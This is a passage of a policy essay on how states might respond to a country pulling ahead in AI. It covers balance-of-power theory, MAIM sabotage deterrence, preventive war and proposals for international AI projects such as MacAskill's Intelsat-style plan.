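Some scholars replied that other states had balanced against the United States. Pape (2005), in *Soft Balancing against the United States*, argued that major powers were using international institutions, economic policy and diplomacy to delay and frustrate American policies without directly challenging American forces. He warned that this soft balancing could develop into military balancing if the United States kept waging preventive wars.

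Paul's first case is Kosovo in 1999. Russia and China feared that a NATO attack on Yugoslavia would set a precedent for intervention in places like Chechnya and Tibet. They kept the UN Security Council from approving the attack, but NATO bombed Yugoslavia anyway. Paul's second case is Iraq, where France, Germany and Russia opposed the American invasion. The United States never got the UN resolution it wanted, and many potential allies withheld troops. Soft balancing made both interventions more expensive but did not stop either.

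Brooks and Wohlforth (2005), in *Hard Times for Soft Balancing*, accused these writers of counting almost any disagreement with the United States as balancing. France left NATO's military command in the 1960s, and nobody thought it had become a geopolitical rival. Brooks and Wohlforth argued that an action is balancing only if a state would not have taken it had the United States been less powerful. They tested whether economic interest, regional security, sincere disagreement about policy, or domestic politics could explain the best-known cases instead.

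Russia sold arms to China and India when its arms industry was producing less than a third of its 1992 output and needed foreign customers to survive. These sales looked like the strongest evidence for soft balancing because they shifted real military power, but Brooks and Wohlforth concluded that Russia would have been just as eager to sell if the United States had cut its military budget by two-thirds. Russia was also building a reactor in Iran worth up to $1 billion, and most experts on Russia saw money as the main motive. The European Union planned a force of 60,000 soldiers mainly because it feared that the United States would do less in Europe. Brooks and Wohlforth traced Germany's opposition to the United States over Iraq to German domestic politics.

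Their test is good, and soft balancing does poorly on it. However, they admit that reliable inside information about such recent decisions was scarce, and a government that was balancing might hide it. Layne, in *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006), added that the absence of a new great power didn't prove that no state was trying to become one. He described "leash-slipping", in which states build up their own strength so they can act without American permission, even if they don't expect to fight the United States. Pape's warning was never fully tested, because the United States invaded no other country in the years after Iraq.

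### How often balancing has worked

Most evidence for balance-of-power theory comes from Europe since about 1500. *The Balance of Power in World History* (2007), edited by Stuart Kaufman, Richard Little and Wohlforth, examined other places and periods, including the ancient Near East, Rome, India and China. It found that one state dominated about as often as several states balanced one another. Potential victims often failed to combine, or did so too late.

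Balancing failed in China during the Warring States period. In the third century BCE, Qin was the strongest of seven large competing states and a clear danger to the other six. They formed several coalitions against it, but these soon fell apart. Qin bribed officials in rival states and made separate deals to keep its opponents divided. It had also reorganized its government to draft and tax its people more effectively than its rivals could. Between 230 and 221 BCE it conquered the other six one at a time, ending with Qi, which had not helped the others.

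States can fail to balance even when all of them understand the danger. Suppose five states each value their independence at 10. Each state that joins a coalition loses 4 and raises the chance of stopping the leader by 20 percentage points. If all five join, they are sure to succeed, and each comes out 6 ahead. But a state's own contribution gains it only 2, a fifth of 10, which is less than the 4 it loses by joining. Each state therefore does better by staying out, and if they all reason this way, nobody resists. A leader can make the problem worse by punishing whoever joins first.

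These cases make the lack of an alliance after 1991 look less surprising. They don't show that domination lasts, since the Qin dynasty collapsed within 15 years of its victory. They also date from before nuclear weapons, when a leading state could conquer its rivals one by one.

### Whether China's rise is balancing

China's economy was about 12 percent the size of America's in 2000 and is now around two-thirds. Mearsheimer, in *Can China Rise Peacefully?* (2014), expected that continued growth would make China a potential equal of the United States and bring back great-power competition. China's rise fits Waltz's prediction in one sense, but China began its economic reforms in 1978, when there were still two superpowers, and would surely have wanted to become rich whoever led the world.

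China does not seem to have strained to match American military power. By outside estimates, it has spent a fairly steady share of its output on its armed forces since the 1990s, a little under 2 percent. A country straining to match a stronger rival would probably have spent a rising share, as the Soviet Union did. Most of the growth in Chinese military power therefore seems to come from economic growth. China has also avoided alliances. Its only mutual defense treaty is with North Korea, and its close partnership with Russia includes no promise of mutual defense.

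Layne replies that a state may concentrate on its economy first and convert its wealth into military power later, which he calls economic prebalancing. That could describe China, but it could also describe any country that wanted its economy to grow, so growth alone can't confirm that a state is prebalancing.

China's recent missile buildup and its reluctance to buy American chips look more like balancing. Brooks and Wohlforth test for balancing by asking whether a government will give up something valuable to limit American power. China seems to be doing so with chips, but it started only after the United States had begun to use its power over the supply chain.

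Several of China's neighbors have drawn closer to the United States. Japan has greatly increased its military spending, and Australia agreed in 2021 to acquire nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help. These states are balancing against China, the large land power nearby, much as Levy and Thompson's findings would suggest.

Scholars still dispute whether the system is unipolar. Brooks and Wohlforth argued in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers in the Twenty-First Century* (2016) that the word "unipolar" leads people to think either that everything has changed or that nothing has. They put China in a class of its own, above every other major power but well below the United States. They expected China to take a long time to catch up because its technology was much less advanced, the military gap was unusually wide, and turning wealth into modern weapons had become much harder.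 In 2023 they still placed the United States "safely above China and far, far above every other country". Shifrinson disagreed in *The Long Unipolar Moment?* (2023), under the heading "The End of the American Era".

Brooks and Wohlforth's argument is still strong on military reach and alliances. It has weakened on technology, at least in AI, where Chinese models are only months behind American ones.

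### What each explanation predicts for an AI leader

None of these theories is about AI, so the predictions that follow are inferences from them and nobody has tested them.

If other states accepted American power because the gap was too wide, we should expect them to resist an AI leader early or not at all. The United States became the only superpower when the Soviet Union suddenly collapsed, so no other state had a chance to prevent it. An AI leader would probably pull ahead over months or years, and other states could see it happening. Rivals that expected its lead to become permanent would have strong reason to act before it did, but many might give in afterward. At present, the gap between American and Chinese models is small enough for China to try to close it alone.

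Walt's theory makes the leading state's behavior more important. He later argued that military balancing against a lone superpower would be unlikely unless it began a major effort to expand. A country that only had the best AI models and sold them widely would therefore meet little more than diplomatic obstruction, but one that ordered other states to shut down their AI programs would be making such an effort. The leading state might also frighten others unintentionally because of the security dilemma.

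Distance would reassure other states less than it has in the past, because an ocean hinders an invading army but not a cyberattack. If AI also made it cheap to occupy a country with robots, the AI leader could threaten distant states in the way that only a neighboring land power used to. If the leader mainly wanted customers, it would look more like the sea powers that attracted allies.

Ikenberry's explanation implies that a leader could keep its allies by promising them reliable access to its AI and a real say in how that AI was used, and by keeping that promise. The sudden withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 was a small departure from this approach, because it cut off allies as well as rivals. Allies would also find the promise harder to believe as the leader's AI improved, because a state that could get workers and weapons from its AI would need allies less.

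Monteiro argues that Russia and China could tolerate American superiority because they could still retaliate against an attack. This implies that if AI seemed likely to take that ability away, they would lose their main reason for restraint and would probably react far more strongly than they did to anything the United States did in the 1990s. States without nuclear weapons would have to choose between siding with the leader and getting a deterrent of their own.

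An attempt at complete domination would thus remove most of the reasons other states had for feeling safe. They would still have to overcome divisions at home and the temptation to let others take the risks. These obstacles only delayed the coalitions against Napoleon, because European states could fail and try again. They needed seven coalitions and more than 20 years to defeat France for good. States facing an AI leader in the middle of an intelligence explosion might have time to form only one coalition.

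## How threatened states could resist an AI leader

States threatened by a state that is pulling ahead in AI could form a coalition, try to catch up individually, side with the leader in return for a share, sabotage the leader's AI projects or go to war. Any of these would have to work before the leader's advantage became decisive. The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Option | What a state needs | How long it takes |
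|---|---|---|
| Building its own AI | Chips, electricity, researchers and tens of billions of dollars | One to several years for a state that starts far behind |
| Pooling resources | Partners, and agreement on who pays and who controls the AI | Several years, going by past joint projects |
| Siding with the leader | Something the leader wants | Weeks or months |
| Sabotage | Skilled hackers or agents, and good intelligence | Hours or days, after months or years of preparation |
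| War | Weapons that can reach the leader's data centers, and a way to survive retaliation | Days, for a state that already has the weapons |

### Catching up, pooling resources or joining the leader

China is the only rival close enough to compete alone. In the RAND collection, Karl Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might not want to come first. They could let the United States reach AGI, use espionage to learn how it was done, and then put the technology to better use than the Americans did. In research from July 2026 that gives this strategy some support, RAND argues that a state that lost the race to advanced AI could pull ahead later if it was somewhat better at managing risks and recovering from accidents. But an AI leader that wanted complete domination would use its lead to stop its rivals from continuing to compete.

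Europe would start from much further back. Besides trailing in models and compute, it attracts only a small share of the world's AI funding, pays much more for electricity than the United States and employs few of the best researchers, according to Negele and colleagues. In 2025 the European Commission announced plans for up to five "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. Even if each chip were twice as powerful as Nvidia's H100, the five together would have less computing power than OpenAI alone had that year. Negele and colleagues want the Commission's president to order a report on how Europe should prepare, modeled on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, but they don't yet propose a European AGI project. The report would be a sensible first step, but at the recent pace of AI progress a year of planning would be a long delay.

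Supporters of a joint project, either within Europe or among a wider group of middle powers, often point to CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, or to the aircraft maker Airbus. Both show that countries can successfully pool money and talent, but both took years. Twelve European states signed CERN's founding convention in 1953, and its first accelerator started up in 1957. Airbus was founded in 1970 and first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003.

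An AI coalition could move faster by starting from an open-weight model a few months behind the best and spending its money on chips. In 2024 the American company xAI installed 100,000 chips in a Memphis factory building in about four months. But the US government could refuse to license the coalition's chip purchases. The coalition could also break up, especially if its members disagreed about who controlled the finished AI or the leader offered one of them a better deal.

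Accepting such a deal is the fastest option. The nearest precedent is Britain's part in building the atomic bomb. Britain started its own project early in the Second World War but couldn't spare the industry to finish it. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, it joined the American effort in return for a promise to share information. In 1946 Congress banned the sharing of atomic secrets, even with Britain. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952, and the United States resumed sharing only in 1958, after Britain had built a hydrogen bomb.

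A junior partner in AI could suddenly lose its share of the benefits once the leader no longer needed its help. Mueller thinks such bargains work best when the benefits are ongoing and depend on good behavior, and when neither side would gain much by breaking the deal. An ally that supplied chipmaking machines might therefore keep some influence for years, but political support alone probably would not be enough.

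### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

States that couldn't catch up and didn't trust the leader's promises might try to stop its AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang base a theory of deterrence on this possibility. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a state close to being the only one with superintelligence would threaten its rivals, because it could use the AI to dominate them or lose control of it and endanger everyone. The rivals would therefore have strong reasons to sabotage the project early. They would also have the means, because the most advanced AI depends on a few enormous data centers, fragile supply chains and companies with weak security. If each side could disable the other's projects, both should expect sabotage and conclude that a bid for monopoly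 isn't worth attempting.

Under MAIM a state would act first, as the United States has against Iran's nuclear program, rather than threaten to retaliate after an attack, as nuclear states do. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) therefore argues that many comparisons with nuclear deterrence are misplaced. Sabotage can discourage a project even if the victim never learns who was responsible. A worried state would start with spying and covert sabotage, then turn to open cyberattacks and eventually to physical attacks on data centers. Each step would warn the leader and give it a chance to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja also want governments to discuss red lines, allow inspections and avoid fortifying data centers in ways that would alarm others.

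Hendrycks and colleagues make a prediction, that rivals will hold each other's projects at risk, and a recommendation, that governments should keep it that way. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), takes the United States as the leader and breaks the prediction into three premises. He gives each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones hold:

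1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 percent).
2. China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60 percent).
3. The United States backs down rather than risk a third world war (about 60 percent).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25 percent. If each were 80 percent, the result would be 51 percent, so fairly small changes in the estimates change the result a lot. The premises also influence one another. China would be less willing to attack a government that it expected to fight back. An American government that expected to back down might choose not to race, which would leave China with nothing to attack.

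Delaney's first premise could fail because Chinese officials misjudge the technology. He notes that influential people in China seem more skeptical than their American counterparts that the current kind of language model will lead to superintelligence. If that skepticism is wrong, China could watch closely and still not see the danger in time.

### Whether rivals would know when to act

AI improves gradually, so its progress gives rivals no signal as clear as a nuclear strike. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney ask at what point on the way to superintelligence China would decide that the United States had gone too far. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest fully autonomous AI research as a red line. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis objects that this is about as late as anyone could react, and that rivals might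 not have time to respond if an intelligence explosion took days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years.

Even a slow intelligence explosion might have no clear beginning. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages are arguably already visible, because AI now does so much of the programming at AI companies. No rival has publicly treated this as crossing a line.

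Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a red line can deter without being exact. The United States has never specified which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, yet other states still seem reluctant to test the limit. But the comparison is imperfect because a state can easily avoid attacking a power grid, whereas an AI company gets closer to automated research just by improving its products. A vague threat may therefore deter an obvious crash program better than it deters gradual progress.

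Rivals would also have to see what the leader was doing. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a state could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI points out that this is circular, because the state would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja think ordinary spying could provide that information, since AI companies' security is so poor. That may be true now, but a leader preparing for an intelligence explosion would have strong reason to improve its security, and rivals could become unable to monitor the project when they most needed to.

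Among the measures that would help MAIM work, Delaney lists not aiming for the highest level of security against foreign states. Rivals could then see more and would have less need for missile strikes. But they and others could also steal the models more easily.

### Whether sabotage would be enough

AI companies save copies of a model throughout its training. If a saboteur corrupts the model, the company can return to an earlier copy and lose only the training done since. Attacks on hardware may also miss some of it. MIRI cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges but probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have hit. Wildeford and Delaney add that a determined government could spread training over many sites or move it underground. In war games Abecassis has taken part in, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects,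 which slowed both countries down without stopping them.

Sabotage that only delays the leader might still be enough. If the follower is six months behind, a six-month delay removes the leader's advantage. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of the theory argues that stealing the leader's model would serve the same purpose, because the danger to a rival comes from the gap between them. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that companies could easily hide or bury data centers that use so much power and give off so much heat. Doing so would take time and money that the leader could otherwise spend on research.

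Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, raise a more basic problem. A state that gives up its AI project loses the project, which is roughly what it would lose if a rival sabotaged it. So it may as well try. Suppose a government values an AI monopoly at *G*, would waste *K* on a failed project, and thinks sabotage has a probability *q* of stopping it. It should try as long as

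(1 − *q*) × *G* > *K*

If *G* is 100 and *K* is 5, sabotage would need more than a 95 percent chance of success to deter it. If a successful attack also did damage worth 100 to the rest of the country, about 48 percent would be enough. MIRI similarly concludes, without calculating thresholds, that sabotage of AI projects alone probably wouldn't deter a highly motivated state, and that threatening wider damage would make the arrangement much more dangerous.

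Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a government that raced anyway. It could push that government toward slower and less alarming methods, and a government that ignored every warning would reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable defense of making such threats, but it gives up part of the original claim that no state would dare to bid for a monopoly.

The leader could also threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on an American data center would be far more provocative. Rehman and colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", while Hendrycks and Khoja say that description fits the state seeking dominance. In a crisis, both sides would probably believe they were defending themselves, which is one reason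 it could escalate.

Some researchers would rather make AI projects harder to attack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to survive attacks, much as nuclear forces became able to survive a first strike. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance. Resilience would discourage small attacks and give a government less reason to panic. But if sabotage no longer worked and a rival still believed it was about to lose its independence, it could be left with only surrender or war.

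### Preventive war as a commitment problem

War hurts both sides, so there is usually some settlement that both should prefer. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon argues that one reason rational governments fight anyway is the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing will force it to keep that promise later. A rival that foresees this may attack while it still has a good chance of winning.

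Suppose two states, an AI leader and a follower, dispute something worth 1 to each. The follower has a 0.5 chance of winning a war today but only a 0.1 chance if it waits until the leader's AI improves, and war costs each side 0.1. Fighting now is worth 0.5 − 0.1, or 0.4, to the follower. If it waits, the leader could expect 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8, from a war and would refuse to settle for less. Waiting is therefore worth at most 0.2 to the follower, so it should fight now. The leader can't guarantee the follower 0.45 forever, though both sides would do better if it could.

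If the losses from war are 0.9 instead, fighting now is worth −0.4, worse than giving up everything in dispute. A nuclear war would probably cause losses at least that large, so nuclear weapons should make preventive war very unattractive.

A government might attack because it expects to keep the war small. Suppose the follower would lose 0.1 by attacking data centers if the conflict stays limited and 0.9 if it turns nuclear, and waiting is still worth at most 0.2. Attacking would then be worth more than waiting whenever the chance of nuclear war was below 25 percent. Katzke and Futerman warn in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that cyberattacks and conventional strikes could make a preemptive attack more likely because they seem less likely to bring full-scale retaliation.

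In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell showed that the speed at which power shifts is crucial to whether states can avoid war. When it shifts slowly, a rising state can often keep the peace by giving its rival a larger share of the benefits now. But if the rival faces a large, sudden and permanent loss of power, even everything the rising state has today may not be enough to compensate it. An American lead that grew over 20 years would leave plenty of time for such bargains, while an intelligence explosion lasting six months might leave almost none.

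A leader could try to make its promises binding. Delaney suggests that the United States could build its AI with a rule against helping to overthrow foreign governments and an instruction to block any attempt to create an AI without that rule. China would need to verify that the rule was there and would hold. Delaney also doubts that the United States would want to restrict itself so tightly.

### What happened to nuclear programs

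Governments have faced similar choices when a rival was about to get nuclear weapons.

| Program | What the opponents did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| China, 1963–64 | The United States considered an attack and sounded out the Soviet Union about joint action | China tested a bomb in October 1964 |
| China, 1969 | The Soviet Union considered striking nuclear sites during a border conflict | No attack; the crisis eased |
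| Iraq, 1981 | Israel bombed a reactor near Baghdad | Iraq began a larger secret program, which ended after the 1991 Gulf War |
| North Korea, 1994 | The United States planned for a strike on a reactor | An agreement froze the reactor for eight years; North Korea tested a bomb in 2006 |
| Syria, 2007 | Israel bombed a reactor | Syria didn't rebuild it |
| Iran, around 2009–10 | The United States and Israel, by most accounts, used Stuxnet | Iran replaced the damaged centrifuges |
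| Iran, June 2025 | Israel and the United States bombed the main nuclear sites | The two countries went to war with Iran again in February 2026 |

The three countries that were bombed had no nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union considered attacking China when China had only a small nuclear arsenal, but held back. This suggests that the United States and China would be very reluctant to bomb each other's data centers, however worried they were.

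The attacks often delayed a program without ending it. A year's delay might have made little difference to Iraq's enemies, but it could matter much more in AI, where leads last only months. AI programs are also harder to destroy. Israel could set back Syria's nuclear program by bombing one building, whereas American AI companies have many large data centers and thousands of people who know how to train a model.

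### How likely a preventive attack is

Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that states would go to war over AI. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until someone builds it. Cyberattacks might not work, and missile strikes would mean attacking a nuclear power. Citing RAND's Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, they find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Training a model doesn't look like preparing an invasion, so a government would have trouble justifying an attack to its allies, its public and perhaps its own generals.

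These reasons would weaken if AI progress became dramatic. Rendall and colleagues think a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, if its rival's AI was visibly going through an intelligence explosion. Mueller mentions that Japan started a disastrous war in 1941 out of strategic desperation. A war could also begin over Taiwan, and once the two sides were fighting, attacks on data centers would seem less extreme.

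Russia might be more likely to attack than China. It has thousands of nuclear weapons and little hope of competing in AI, so it can't expect to catch up by waiting. Hendrycks and Khoja think such a state might prefer preventive war if it could neither sabotage the leader's project nor steal its models. Mueller, again citing Burdette and Demelash, notes that a state that already had AGI could also strike first, attacking its rivals' programs to keep its advantage.

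A deliberate attack on a nuclear-armed AI leader seems unlikely while AI progresses at roughly its present pace. It would become much more plausible if other governments believed, even wrongly, that the leader was months away from disarming them.

### Whether a race defeats itself

Advocates of a race to build superintelligence assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and determined to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions but argue that they make racing extremely dangerous, because it could provoke an attack. If superintelligence would leave China helpless, a rational and well-informed China should be willing to take great risks to stop an American project.

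They see only three ways to escape this danger. China might not understand what was at stake, but the case for racing assumes that it does. The project might stay secret, but its size makes that unlikely. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be close and the United States could lose it. Even a winner could lose control of the AI, and whoever ran the project could become too powerful for American democracy to restrain.

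This is a strong reply to anyone who expects both total victory and a passive China. It is weaker against someone who thinks the Chinese government will understand superintelligence eventually, but too late to stop the United States. Chinese officials' reluctance to buy American chips suggests that such a delay is possible. Counting on the delay would still be poor policy, because an all-out American race would be one of the surest ways to convince those officials that superintelligence matters.

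Game theory makes the disagreement clearer. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first set out the race as its advocates see it. Each number is the value of the outcome to a government:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Government holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Government races** | 4 | 2 |

The choice between racing and holding back is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get a payoff of 2, although both would get 3 if they held back. Trust doesn't help, because a government that is certain its rival will hold back would still do better by racing.

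Suppose that racing alone could provoke a preventive war worth −6. If the chance of war is *q*, racing alone is worth 4 − 10*q*. Once *q* is above 10 percent, this is less than the 3 each side gets when both hold back, so a government that trusts its rival to hold back should hold back too. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt like the one Jervis described, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a modest risk of war could change the best strategy. The threat of sabotage could have the same effect, which is the most convincing part of the case for MAIM.

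Root's models for RAND are less encouraging. In the simplest one, cooperation between the United States and China brings the most economic growth, but sabotage is each side's best choice whatever the other does. The result looks more like the constant sabotage in Abecassis's war games than like stable deterrence. Adding decisive new weapons, repeated rounds or preemptive strikes makes the competition worse. The effect of repeated rounds is surprising, because they often help players cooperate by letting each punish the other later. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds growing shared risks, such as misuse and loss of control.

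Even two governments that wanted to cooperate would need to check on each other. Katzke and Futerman think they could, because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. In the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are so closely connected that inspectors would need access to each country's military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe's argument is stronger for now, since AI companies use the same models and data centers to serve customers and do research. A separate government project would be easier to identify, but the race might already have begun by the time one existed.

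## Who would hold the lead: a state, a coalition or an international project

The danger that a leader in AI poses to other states depends partly on who controls its AI. One government could hold the lead alone, a group of allies could share it, or most of the world's states could jointly own a single project.

| Holder | Who decides | Who benefits | Who stays outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| One government | Its leaders, within whatever limits its laws set | Its citizens, and foreigners it chooses to help | Every other state, including allies |
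| A bloc of allies | The members, with the strongest probably dominant | Members, and countries that accept the bloc's terms | Rival powers |
| A project open to most states | Governments, under voting rules they would have to negotiate | In principle, everyone | States that refuse to join or break the rules |

### The case for a coalition of democracies

Anthropic's Dario Amodei made the best-known case for a coalition in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He expects AI to improve propaganda and surveillance, and sees no strong reason to think it will favor democracy by itself. He therefore proposes an "entente strategy", in which democracies secure the AI supply chain, build AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from their adversaries. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority, and would share AI's benefits with countries that supported its efforts to promote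 democracy, much as the American Atoms for Peace program of the 1950s shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually be better off accepting the same bargain than continuing to compete. Amodei hopes this would lead to an "eternal 1991", a world where democracies keep the upper hand.

He gave a darker reason in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). If one country's military controlled AI equivalent to a nation of geniuses and other countries had nothing comparable, he thinks those countries would be like mice at war with humans. Only similarly powerful AI could defend them. An intelligence explosion might also make the leading country hard to catch, so he wants to make sure it isn't a dictatorship.

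Aschenbrenner, like Amodei, values a lead because it leaves time for safety work. In *Situational Awareness*, he adds that once the coalition was clearly going to win, it could offer its rivals a share of the benefits and promise not to interfere in their affairs.

However, the time a coalition spends on safety uses up its lead. If it spent 18 months of a two-year lead on safety, it would have only six months' advantage left to impress its rivals.

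### Objections to the coalition

Forming a coalition to win an AI race might provoke that race. In *The Hopium Wars*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls the entente strategy a delusion and argues that if the United States races China to AGI, "the only winners will be machines". He adds that some people privately call the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China".

Chinese leaders would find plenty of support for that reading in Amodei's essays. He wants democracies to have AI that can get around censorship, and imagines giving everyone an AI version of Srđa Popović, who helped bring down Serbia's Slobodan Milošević. He also wants intelligence agencies to use AI to weaken autocracies from the inside, and considers the view that autocracy may become unacceptable once powerful AI exists. China's leaders might give up an AI program in return for cures and economic growth, but they are unlikely to accept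 a deal that would remove them from power. They would much prefer Aschenbrenner's promise of noninterference, if they could believe it.

Allies worry instead about how much power the United States would have within the coalition. It would be by far the strongest member, with about half of the coalition's economic output and most of its best AI companies. Amodei's account of the entente doesn't explain how members would make decisions. In June 2026, the American government cut off its allies' access to two leading models, along with everyone else's.

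The leader's own government might also misuse its AI. Amodei compares AI in democratic hands to an immune system, which can attack the body it protects. He mainly fears that a handful of people could command an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. He would ban mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home, and suggests that branches other than the executive might have to oversee autonomous weapons. He admits that existing law has gaps. In his example, the US government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the Constitution, and AI could work out each speaker's loyalties.

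These limits are sensible, but a government would have to accept them before it became powerful enough to ignore them. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons suggests that a government may not want to accept them.

### A single authority over the whole world

Any leader that achieved complete domination would become what Bostrom calls a singleton, the only decision-maker at the highest level. By his definition, a singleton must also be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory, such as taxation. It could be a dictatorship, a democratic world government or an AI.

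A singleton is attractive because it could solve problems that separate states can't. It could enforce promises between states, and so end arms races and prevent wars. It could also stop anyone from building a weapon that might kill everyone, and slow the development of a dangerous technology without the risk that a rival would pull ahead.

But nobody could remove a bad world government. The Khmer Rouge killed well over a million Cambodians before Vietnam invaded and overthrew it in 1979. A world government would have no neighbors to invade it, and if it had AI soldiers and police, its own forces might never refuse an order. Even a well-meaning singleton could make a serious mistake and have no other society to learn from. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of permanent bad government as high for an American national project and as medium even for the worldwide halt to advanced AI that they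 prefer.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes how a project could become a singleton without planning to. Whoever runs the first AGI project has to decide what its AI should value and whom it should obey. The simplest choice is to give the project's board the final say. If an intelligence explosion then put the project far ahead of everyone else, the board would decide what happened to the world, including whether to give power away. A private company is the least likely to get that far, because its government could take it over first.

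They conclude that several democracies should govern the project together, so that the others could resist if one became authoritarian. They don't favor giving every country a say. They reason that moving from one ruler to a coalition of 100 million people multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while including the whole world multiplies it again by only about 80. This is a good argument against dictatorship, but it would not persuade the billions of people outside the coalition, who would have no more say than under a single ruler.

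### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States offered to give up its monopoly on atomic weapons. In March a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant capable of making material for bombs. Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations in June, adding punishments for violators that no Security Council member could veto. Under his plan, the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

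Five days later the Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban and destroy all atomic weapons and work out controls afterward. It also refused to give up its veto or to open its industry to inspection by an authority it expected the United States to dominate. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further without Soviet agreement.

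Stalin was already building a bomb and might have rejected any terms. But even a peaceful Soviet government would have had reason to hesitate, because for years the United States would have had bombs while the Soviet Union had none and had to admit foreign inspectors. An AI leader that offered to share control after it had built superintelligence would be asking its rivals for even more trust.

### MacAskill's international project

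In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill tentatively proposes a project modeled on Intelsat, which a group of governments set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. The project would have nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the chip industry depends on. Other countries, including China, could join later. Taiwan would not be a founder, to make it easier for China to join. Members would agree not to train the most advanced models outside the project. With no close competitor, the project could pause for months at a time during an intelligence explosion.

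The voting rules are meant to attract the United States without letting it rule alone. Votes would depend on investment. The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares and the other founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to all countries in good standing, and the remaining 23 percent would be for sale. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them by itself. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

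This limit on American power could easily fail. Companies can buy shares but can't vote. If they bought all of the 23 percent on sale and only the other shares carried votes, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, just over two-thirds. It would then need only the agreement of five other founders, a requirement that MacAskill's draft treaty leaves out. Negotiators could fix this by capping any one country's vote.

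Shared custody is meant to stop the United States from taking over the finished AI. The project would encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could unlock them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and every founder's leaders would have access to switches that could shut down the data centers. But a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so soldiers who seized a working data center might still get them unless the switches shut it down in time.

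Benefit sharing gives countries outside the project a reason not to steal its models or attack it. They would need permission to train very large models and could not attack members. In return they would get cheap access to AI, a share of the profits and a promise that the members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the rules would lose all trade related to AI.

This would be a generous offer to a small, poor country but probably not to China. The 10 percent set aside for countries in good standing would be divided half equally and half by population, so China would get about 0.9 percent of the profits. Even if the project earned $100 trillion a year, roughly today's world output, China's share would equal only about a twentieth of its present economy. China could buy more shares, but it would still give up its own advanced AI for a minority vote.

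MacAskill thinks the other founders could push the United States to accept his terms by threatening to withhold chipmaking equipment. He admits such threats look unlikely today but expects governments to behave very differently if they believe that AGI is close and that they could lose all their power.

MacAskill also has a more modest proposal, which Forethought published the same day, for a global convention. The United States would promise in advance to pause advanced AI for one month once a panel of experts judged that an intelligence explosion was beginning. During that month, governments that had also paused would send delegates to draft treaties on AI, new weapons and resources in space. MacAskill suggests that the delegates could agree to carry out all further AI development through an international project. The timing is the best part of the idea, because other countries could still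 bargain by threatening to withhold equipment or steal models. But a month is very short for so many treaties, and the United States might ignore them once it had superintelligence.

### The AI Futures Project's Plan A

Nobody would hold a decisive lead under Plan A, which *AI 2040* recommends to governments. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published the plan in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree to prevent an intelligence explosion, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

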